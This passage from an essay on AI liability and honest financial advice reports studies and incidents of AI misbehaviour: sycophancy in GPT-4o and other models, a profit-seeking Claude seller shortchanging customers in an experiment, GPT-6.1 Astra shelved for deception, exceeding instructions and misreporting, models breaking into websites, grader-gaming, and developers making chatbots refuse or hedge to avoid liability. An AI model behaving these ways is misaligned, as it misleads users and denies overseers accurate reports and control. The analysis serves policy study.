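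Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, examined 26,625 corporate bond rating announcements from 2006 to 2012. They found that after the Act, rating agencies gave lower ratings that were no more accurate. For companies in similar condition, the odds of a "junk" rating (below investment grade) rose by 19%. The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating for a bond that did not default within a year, rose by 84%, or about 14 percentage points for an average bond.

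Investors also seemed to learn less from downgrades. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the Act and 0.65% after it. The reaction to upgrades stayed the same.

The figure for false warnings is weaker evidence than it looks. Few junk bonds default in any one year, so the measure counts nearly every junk rating as a mistake. The raw share of false warnings fell from 45% of ratings to 39%, and the increase appears only after adjusting for the companies' improving finances. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, so the researchers could not test whether the agencies now missed fewer defaults. Congress wanted to prevent that kind of mistake, which also cost the Australian councils their money in *Bathurst*.

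Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2023), in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, studied 1,180 rating events between 2003 and 2014 and reached a different conclusion. For companies that were simple to analyse, downgrades moved bond prices roughly 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points more after the Act than in the years before the crisis. The effect of downgrades did not change significantly for complex companies, such as banks and firms with many lines of business. They attribute this to agencies doing more research only where it was cheap.

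The choice of baseline probably explains part of the disagreement. Dimitrov and colleagues' "before" period includes the crisis, when downgrades moved prices the most, according to Jankowitsch and colleagues. Downgrades in almost any calmer period would look uninformative by comparison.

It is also doubtful that liability caused the improvement that Jankowitsch and colleagues found. The Act began to remove rules that pushed some investors into highly rated bonds, but insurers and mutual funds still had similar reasons to care about ratings. The improvement came mainly from bonds that insurers and mutual funds seldom held. Since the new liability applied no matter who held the bond, this pattern suggests that removing the rules caused much of the improvement.

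Another comparison is between S&P, which is paid by the companies it rates, and Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. Francesca Toscano found that S&P's ratings were lower than those of Egan-Jones after the Act, according to Mike Ilitch School of Business' *Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal*. Lower ratings could mean that S&P had stopped inflating its clients' ratings or that it had become too cautious. Jankowitsch and colleagues read Toscano's evidence as showing that ratings became more informative, which conflicts with the findings of Dimitrov and colleagues.

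The agencies' reaction to another section of the Act is not in dispute. That section made them liable as experts for ratings that appeared, with their consent, in the official documents for new securities, and they refused consent. The market for asset-backed securities, which are investments built from loans such as mortgages, then froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for that market.

The Dodd-Frank Act also had drawbacks for companies that depended on ratings. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, estimate that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar unrated companies. They attribute this to fear of a further downgrade.

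### Advisers who sell annuities

The best evidence that liability can improve advice comes from annuities, contracts that turn savings into an income. A financial adviser who recommends one may have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. Case law imposes this duty on every adviser in only some US states.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used records of individual sales to compare deferred annuities, which start paying out at a later date, in states with and without the duty. The duty raised clients' returns, adjusted for risk, by 0.25 percentage points. For someone with $100,000 invested, that is worth:

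0.0025 × $100,000 = $250 a year.

The number of affected firms entering the market fell by 16%, but in an earlier draft Bhattacharya and colleagues found no fall in the volume of annuities sold. The published study finds that the duty raised returns both by adding fixed costs, such as lawyers and training, that drove some firms away and by making bad advice more expensive to give. Its simulations predict that a stricter duty would improve advice further.

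In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang studied variable annuities, whose value depends on investments. Brokers' commissions ranged from nothing to more than 10% of what the client paid, and were higher for worse products. Sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

The main limitation here is that a product's returns do not show what the adviser told the client. An adviser could comply with the duty by selling a better annuity and still describe it badly. A fiduciary duty includes a duty of loyalty as well as a duty of care, so it goes further than the duty of care that the shop owner would have to establish. Outsiders also cannot fully check the result, because some of the data are confidential.

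### A laboratory market for expert services

In real markets, other things usually change along with the law, so its effect is hard to isolate. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, avoided this problem by building a laboratory market in which 936 students played customers and sellers. A credence good is something a customer cannot judge even after buying it, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary, and much advice fits this description.

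Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, but only the seller could tell which. A cheap service cost the seller 2 points and cured only minor problems, while a thorough one cost 6 and cured both. A cured customer received 10 points, less the price. A customer who did not trust the sellers could stay out of the market and keep 1.6. Groups of eight students played 16 rounds, and the researchers switched four features on and off:

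- Liability: the seller had to supply a service that cured the problem.
- Verifiability: the customer could see which service the seller had supplied, and paid the price for that service.
- Reputation: customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds.
- Competition: customers could choose among four sellers.

The table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that the students actually achieved.

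| Market | No liability or verifiability | Verifiability only | Liability only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation or competition | 18% | 16% | 84% |
| Reputation | 27% | 30% | 72% |
| Competition | 13% | 34% | 92% |
| Both | 14% | 46% | 96% |

In the basic market, sellers gave the cheap service to 53% of the customers with serious problems. When customers could recognise sellers, the rate was 56%, though overcharging fell. Competition lowered prices and attracted more customers, many of whom got the wrong service. Without liability, the lowest rate was 46%, which required all three of the other features. With liability, the market worked well in every version, though sellers still often charged for the thorough service after supplying the cheap one.

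In this experiment, however, liability was a rule of the game. The software did not let sellers break it, so no customer had to find a lawyer. The same numbers can show what would happen if customers had to sue. A seller who gives the cheap service to someone with a serious problem saves 6 − 2 = 4 points, and the customer loses the 10 points that a cure was worth. If one victim in ten recovered those 10 points, the seller would expect to pay:

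0.1 × 10 = 1 point.

Cheating would still be profitable. It would stop being profitable only if more than 40% of victims recovered their loss.

The result of a single experiment can also be due to chance. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016) reports repeats of 18 experiments published between 2011 and 2014, of which 11 found a significant effect in the same direction as the original. The effect of liability appeared again in at least one later test with different players. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran a single-round version online with about 300 people in each role, and liability raised his measure of efficiency from 61% to 84%.

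Erlei then replaced the human sellers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and told it to earn as much as possible for its owner. It gave every customer the cheap service whenever the rules allowed. Without liability, 44% of customers were willing to use the AI seller, compared with 66% for human sellers. With liability, 78% were willing to use either kind of seller, and efficiency in the AI market rose from 37% to 84%. The model was told to be selfish, so the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary chatbot treats its users. Newer models may also behave differently.

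A further version of Erlei's experiment suggests that disclosure could substitute for liability. Human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its goal, and many told it to maximise the combined earnings of seller and customer. When customers could see each seller's choice, they avoided sellers who had chosen selfish goals, and the market did very well even without liability. The benefit disappeared when the goals were hidden. Real developers would find this harder to copy, because a tendency such as sycophancy comes from training and may not match any goal the company could state.

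### Why liability sometimes buys only caution

Liability produced better advice in the annuity market and the laboratory, more warnings from auditors, and mixed results for ratings. This is probably because some advisers can protect themselves without being more accurate. An annuity seller who wants to make a sale has to recommend something, and the recommendation that is easiest to defend in court is usually the one that suits the client. The students who played sellers in the laboratory could not refuse a customer or hedge. Auditors can add a warning and rating agencies can lower a rating, and they have little to fear if it proves unnecessary. Dimitrov and colleagues point out that an investor may sue when a company with a good rating defaults, but hardly anyone challenges a poor rating because the company survived.

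Concern for reputation does not remove this bias and may strengthen it. The two largest agencies, Moody's and S&P, have more reputation to lose in industries where their competitor Fitch has a small market share. In the quarter of the market where Fitch's share was smallest, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold after the Act, because the two agencies were protecting their reputations by issuing more pessimistic ratings.

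The evidence on auditors and rating agencies makes it more likely that a developer liable for wrong or sycophantic answers would simply make its chatbot refuse or hedge. The studies give more reason to expect a good result from liability for false claims about a chatbot's own research than from liability for bad answers in general, because the most cautious alternative to falsely saying "I have checked the official page" is "I have not checked the official page", which is true and useful.

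### Differences between a chatbot and a human adviser

Liability that is too small to affect a human adviser could still affect an AI developer. A law on human advisers has to influence each of them separately, while a change to one model affects millions of answers. Suppose better practice avoids 10 cents of expected damages per answer. An adviser who answers 500 questions a year would save $50, and so would not spend $1,000 on training. A developer whose chatbot answers 50 million questions a year would save $5 million, which would pay for a lot of work on the model.

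Scale also magnifies the effect of defensive reactions. Even in the laboratory's basic market, 27% of sellers supplied the right service in every round when nothing forced them to. In a profession with thousands of members, people like that soften the effect of a badly designed rule. But if a developer stops its chatbot from answering questions about grants, all its users lose that service at once. In this respect, AI advice is more like credit rating, where a few agencies could freeze a market by refusing consent, than like selling annuities.

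Developers can also measure error rates before release, which should make liability more effective. An auditor may wait years to learn whether a warning was justified. A developer that has tested how often its model gets things wrong, gives in or refuses without good reason can choose changes that reduce errors over changes that only add warnings.

Such tests could also correct the bias that seems to have affected ratings. A test can easily show that a chatbot refused 3,000 questions that a competitor answered correctly, whereas proving that one bond deserved a better rating is hard. A court or regulator could then hold needless refusals against a developer as well as wrong answers. This advantage shrinks if the law mainly punishes developers that have test results on file, as fraud law may do.

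Chat logs make liability more effective because they show what the adviser said, which is often the main dispute when the advice was spoken. But the laboratory results suggest that a record does little by itself. Under verifiability, customers knew which service they had received, but the basic market did no better because they still did not know which one they had needed. The shop owner likewise cannot learn from a log of the chatbot's promise about the grant that the promise is wrong. The developer's internal log would help more against deception, but the shop owner does not have it.

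Companies may also avoid creating the records that matter most. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, warns that firms hide the findings of investigations so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence. It says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance, and sees no reason to expect AI companies to behave differently. A chat log can also hurt the user, because it records what she wrote. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes "blame leakage" from an AI system to its user, which could reduce the user's compensation. The paper proposes making the companies involved jointly liable for the share of blame that shifts to the user.

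Many losses from AI advice are small, which makes liability less effective, and this is probably the most important difference from the cases involving human advisers. The lenders who sue auditors and the investors who sue rating agencies often have millions at stake, and even one annuity can hold much of a person's savings. Somebody who loses £500 by following a chatbot's advice has little reason to sue. If few victims recover their losses, AI liability will be more like the version of the laboratory rule in which one victim in ten is paid and cheating remains profitable. A developer's large number of users offsets this only if the total compensation it expects to pay exceeds the cost of fixing the fault.

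*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) considers AI legal services that are reliable overall but occasionally ruin a user's case. It argues that leaving the loss with those few users weakens the provider's incentive to improve. It recommends liability insurance that pays victims through a simple procedure and charges providers premiums based on how well their systems perform. Such insurance might help because premiums could reflect thousands of small losses that would never reach a court. But a developer that expects few successful claims has no strong reason to buy it.

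Weak liability could be worse than none for some users. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which doctors use a company's AI and are liable for the results. As liability rises from a low level, doctors at first use the AI less for disadvantaged patients, for whom accuracy is more expensive to achieve. The company finds it worthwhile to make the AI more accurate for these patients only when liability exceeds a threshold. No data support the threshold, but the same could happen with financial advice. A grant body facing a few modest claims might switch off its chatbot long before the developer had reason to retrain it.

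## Whether users and markets reward honest AI

The best experiments so far suggest that users like flattery, so the fear of losing customers may not give developers a reason to prevent it without lawsuits. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first gave 11 models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. In 2,000 of the cases, members of an online forum had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

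### How users rate flattering answers

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. About two thirds imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. The other 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with a flattering or a critical model. People who got the flattering version became more convinced they were right, by 25% in the live chats and by up to 62% in the imagined disputes. They also became less willing to apologise or put things right.

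Participants still rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted the model more. They also said they were about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Some called the model "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. An earlier version of the research, Cheng (2025), had 1,604 participants and reported almost the same gap between models and humans, at 50%.

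In one experiment, researchers showed all participants AI-written replies but told half the participants that a person had written them. Participants trusted the replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but the flattery influenced them just as much. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, thinks users already know that models flatter them (Stanford University, 2026). That knowledge may weaken a user's legal claim, but the experiment suggests that distrusting a chatbot does little to protect her from its flattery.

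The participants were discussing quarrels rather than money, and they rated the answers before anything had gone wrong. The shop owner would probably have rated the chatbot highly on the day it agreed with her and poorly on the day the grant body refused her application. The study also measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back. And it compared flattery with outright disapproval, so it doesn't show how users would rate an answer like "This grant won't cover a refit, but another one might."

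Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem of sycophancy, and they want regulators to require tests for it before a model is released. Their results support the narrower claim that flattery brings a developer some goodwill in the short term. In the economic model, the custom lost per sycophantic answer is then negative, meaning that the developer gains business, at least until the user discovers how much money the answer lost her.

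### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 fits the experiments well. It released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after users posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd and even dangerous ideas. OpenAI said in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead.

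Ordinary customer feedback therefore helped cause the problem, and public ridicule probably ended it. Legal pressure is a less likely explanation because of the timing. The first wrongful death suit over ChatGPT came four months later, and state attorneys general did not write to the company about sycophancy until December. The visible pressure came from the public, though business customers may have complained privately.

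Ridicule works best against flattery that is funny or shocking. A screenshot of a chatbot agreeing that a grant covers shop refits would not embarrass anybody, because most people would not know the answer was wrong. Cheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, among other models, using disputes in which it had sided with the person in the wrong.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% in the company's own tests. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers GPT-4o back. Besides missing the flattery, some users preferred the older model's writing or had built their work around it. Still, other developers could see that making a model less agreeable can annoy paying customers. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose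 it each day.

### Wrong answers about money

Customers have more reason to punish plain mistakes, because nobody wants to be told the wrong tax deadline. Tests suggest that AI tools have made many such mistakes when giving financial advice. In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Its experts gave the best tool, Perplexity, 71%, ChatGPT 64%, and the worst, Meta AI, 55%. The scores also reflect qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so they do not show what share of the answers were wrong.

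In one of the Which? questions, which resembled the shop owner's case, the user asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, when the real limit on these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules. Because they built their answers on the user's false premise, the error also looks a lot like sycophancy.

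Tax calculations produced a clearer error rate. In July 2025 the software company Column Tax published TaxCalcBench, which asks models to calculate simplified American federal tax returns. The best model got fewer than a third of them right. Developers have since replaced all the models in both tests with much more capable ones, so the figures describe what users faced in 2025, not what they face now.

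Bad publicity does not always make a deployer withdraw a faulty chatbot. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that New York City's official chatbot for businesses was telling them to break the law, for example by saying that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. The city strengthened its warnings but left the chatbot running. Business owners could not take their custom to another city government. The shop owner in variant C also has no market power over the grant body, although she has a good legal claim against it.

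Users can punish a chatbot only for errors they notice, and the tone of an answer doesn't help them notice many. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. A user who checked only the hedged answers would have missed three quarters of the errors, and 40.2% of the answers without a hedge were wrong.

The same study included questions that left out an essential detail, as if the shop owner had asked whether "the business grant" covers refits without saying which grant. Models sometimes responded by asking for clarification. Of the 471 responses that gave an answer instead, only 27 (5.7%) stated the assumption they made or mentioned the missing detail. A user could easily get an answer that is correct for a different grant and not realise it.

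### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often a model guesses when it does not know. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of the companies that make them, asks difficult factual questions in fields including business, law and health. It calls the result the hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

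The rate excludes correct answers. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/(10 + 30) = 25%.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and its Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. Some models probably guess even more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46. It must therefore have got about 22% wrong, which gives a rate of:

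22/32 = 69%.

The same arithmetic shows what the difference means for a user who asks 100 hard questions. The figures are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

Fable 5.1 gives nine more right answers than Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. If a missing answer does no harm, Carbon is the better adviser whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong answer clearly does that much harm to someone about to spend £30,000 on a refit.

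The spread bears on whether a developer has been careless. A claimant could argue that OpenAI should have made its model guess less, since Google managed to. Carbon is the better example for her, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0% and be useless, while Carbon had the highest net score of any model on the test and came close to GPT-6.2 Astra in overall ability. OpenAI has also shown that it can reduce guessing. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% in the preceding model to 51% in GPT-6 Astra. (That 51% is not comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the newer version leaves out the easiest questions.)

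OpenAI would have some good replies. The benchmark tests what a model can recall, but a chatbot that looks up the grant rules does not need to remember them. Users may prefer a model that attempts more questions. A low rate does not show whether the model gives in when somebody argues with it. The argument also concerns only breach, so it does not help a claimant who cannot establish a duty of care.

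### Why tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) explain convincingly why models guess so much. They compare a model to a student guessing in an exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a model scores best by always guessing. Developers want high scores and train their models accordingly.

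Subtracting k points for each wrong answer changes this. Guessing then pays only if:

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k/(1 + k).

With a penalty of one point, as in Artificial Analysis' net score, a model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. Real stakes can demand much more. Suppose a right answer about the grant saves the shop owner £100 of effort, while a wrong one costs her £12,000. The penalty is then 120 times the reward, and the chatbot should answer without a warning only if it is at least this sure:

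120/121 = 99.2%.

Kalai and colleagues want the popular benchmarks to change their scoring because they think a few separate hallucination tests would achieve little while the main leaderboards still reward guesses. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same criticism when it launched its benchmark, on which all but three of the models tested at the time were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

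Its main ranking now includes a modest reward for restraint. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives knowledge 10% of the weight in its Intelligence Index and avoiding hallucination 5%. If a model's score on the second part is 100 minus its hallucination rate, cutting the rate from 59% to 4% would raise its overall score by:

0.05 × 55 = 2.75 points.

A model would lose only 0.1 points on this index for each percentage point of accuracy it gave up by declining to guess, so a developer would almost certainly gain by making its model more honest. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra came second overall with a rate of 59%, fourteen months after OpenAI's own researchers explained the guessing problem. OpenAI may have judged that other benchmarks and its users' preferences mattered more, or it may not have found a way to cut guessing without making the model worse at something else.

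Developers evidently think customers care about hallucination, since they advertise low rates. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI had changed this to 2% by the end of the afternoon, and had lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers so that they were its best estimate and users could make meaningful comparisons.

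Customers would struggle to make a meaningful comparison. OpenAI reported a rate of 2% for GPT-6 Astra, while Artificial Analysis reported 51%. Both could be right, since they used different questions and Artificial Analysis calculates its rate only from the questions a model failed to answer correctly. But few people choosing a subscription would know that, and the market cannot do much to reward the most honest model when each company chooses its own denominator.

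### Deception and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Customers can hardly punish deception they never discover. The clearest example of a company acting on deception came from internal testing. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

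OpenAI gave up real revenue, at least for a while, without a court or regulator ordering it to. Several pressures could have contributed:

- Business customers were an obvious concern. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. A company cannot leave an agent unsupervised if it exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done.
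- OpenAI's reputation was already suffering, because unreleased models had broken into other organisations' websites during tests.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection regulator, had begun an investigation that summer.
- Dozens of people were suing OpenAI, but mostly over conversations that they said had led to injury or death, which has less to do with an agent exceeding its instructions.

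The public evidence is not enough to distinguish the first three explanations, and OpenAI's staff may simply have thought that releasing the model would be wrong. There is little sign that liability for purely financial loss from bad advice played a part, which counts against the view that companies fix deception only when they might have to pay the victims. But OpenAI was worried about an agent that might do serious damage, and it is unclear whether the company would have delayed a launch because a chatbot sometimes claimed to have read a web page it had not opened.

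Its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks later. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers that model "pretty misaligned" too. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he describes it as very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted, and says that most of the feedback he saw was negative. Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and promised to prioritize this. His promise shows that complaints reach the top of the company, but it is ambiguous, because a model can become nicer to work with by following instructions more faithfully or by agreeing with people more often.

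### What public authorities have done

Public authorities can act on losses too small for anyone to sue over. A regulator can treat thousands of these losses as one case without having to show that the developer owed each user a duty of care.

In December 2025 a group of American attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, sent a letter warning 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about sycophancy (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the attorneys general treat sycophantic and delusional answers as "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users. They argue that such answers may already break state laws that require companies to warn of risks and forbid them to market defective products.

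That theory could cover a chatbot that flatters somebody into a bad investment, but the attorneys general cited more serious harms. MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* lists a murder-suicide, two teenagers' suicides and at least three other deaths among them.

Eight states followed with lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their central claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that its protections for young people lead the industry. Such cases can involve very large sums. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's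 safety.

A threat on that scale might make OpenAI reduce sycophancy in all conversations, including those about money. The training that makes a model agree with a deluded user probably also makes it agree with a mistaken shop owner. But OpenAI could instead leave financial advice as it is and add safeguards only for teenagers or for conversations about health and violence. Most of the protections it mentioned in its defence are of this kind.

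CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed in October that the FTC had demanded information from both companies about possible breaches of consumer protection law. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials matter most for financial advice, because they would show whether a company advertised its chatbot as more reliable than its own tests suggested.

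Regulators have already acted against smaller companies over claims of that sort. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when it was only 53% accurate in independent testing. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals and claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures. A similar rule for chatbots would make OpenAI's 2% much easier to compare with its competitors' numbers.

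Enforcement also has weaknesses. Since the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v FTC* (2021), the FTC has found it harder to get money back for consumers, so a successful case might change an advertisement without compensating anybody. A company can also avoid enforcement over accuracy claims by not making any. Nobody can yet tell whether the letter, the lawsuits or the subpoenas have changed how models answer questions about money. Researchers could run the same sycophancy test on models released before and after December 2025, but they would struggle to rule out ordinary technical progress as the cause of any change.

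### What insurers exclude and sell

Insurers might reward honesty even if users do not, because an insurer that must pay for a chatbot's mistakes wants to know how often the chatbot makes them. So far, many insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage and would rarely have paid for the shop owner's loss anyway.

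Professional liability policies cover careless advice. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies, which would remove cover for almost any claim connected with a company's use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own at that point. An accountant whose policy had such an exclusion would have to pay for a chatbot's mistake personally, and would have good reason to check its answers or stop using it.

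Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. Armilla, a Toronto company, began offering it through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla tests a system before insuring it and pays only if the system later performs worse than expected, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018 and also examines a system before insuring it. In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with a safety standard, and its auditors test for hallucinations and other faults.

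These insurers say they assess a system's performance before setting terms, so accuracy should affect what a customer pays. They don't publish price lists, so outsiders can't tell how much a business would save by choosing a model that guesses less. Insurance against a decline in performance also gives only a limited incentive. A chatbot that was right 85% of the time from the start would be meeting expectations, so a policy like Armilla's would not pay for the losses its errors caused.

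The buyers are mostly deployers, because they have something to insure. In variant C, the grant body could be liable to the shop owner and might pay a lower premium for a chatbot that states the grant rules correctly. An insurer could check that quite easily by comparing the chatbot's answers with the published rules. To price sycophancy, it would have to test how often the chatbot changed correct answers when users disputed them. To price deception, it would need the developer's activity logs, which the deployer may not have.
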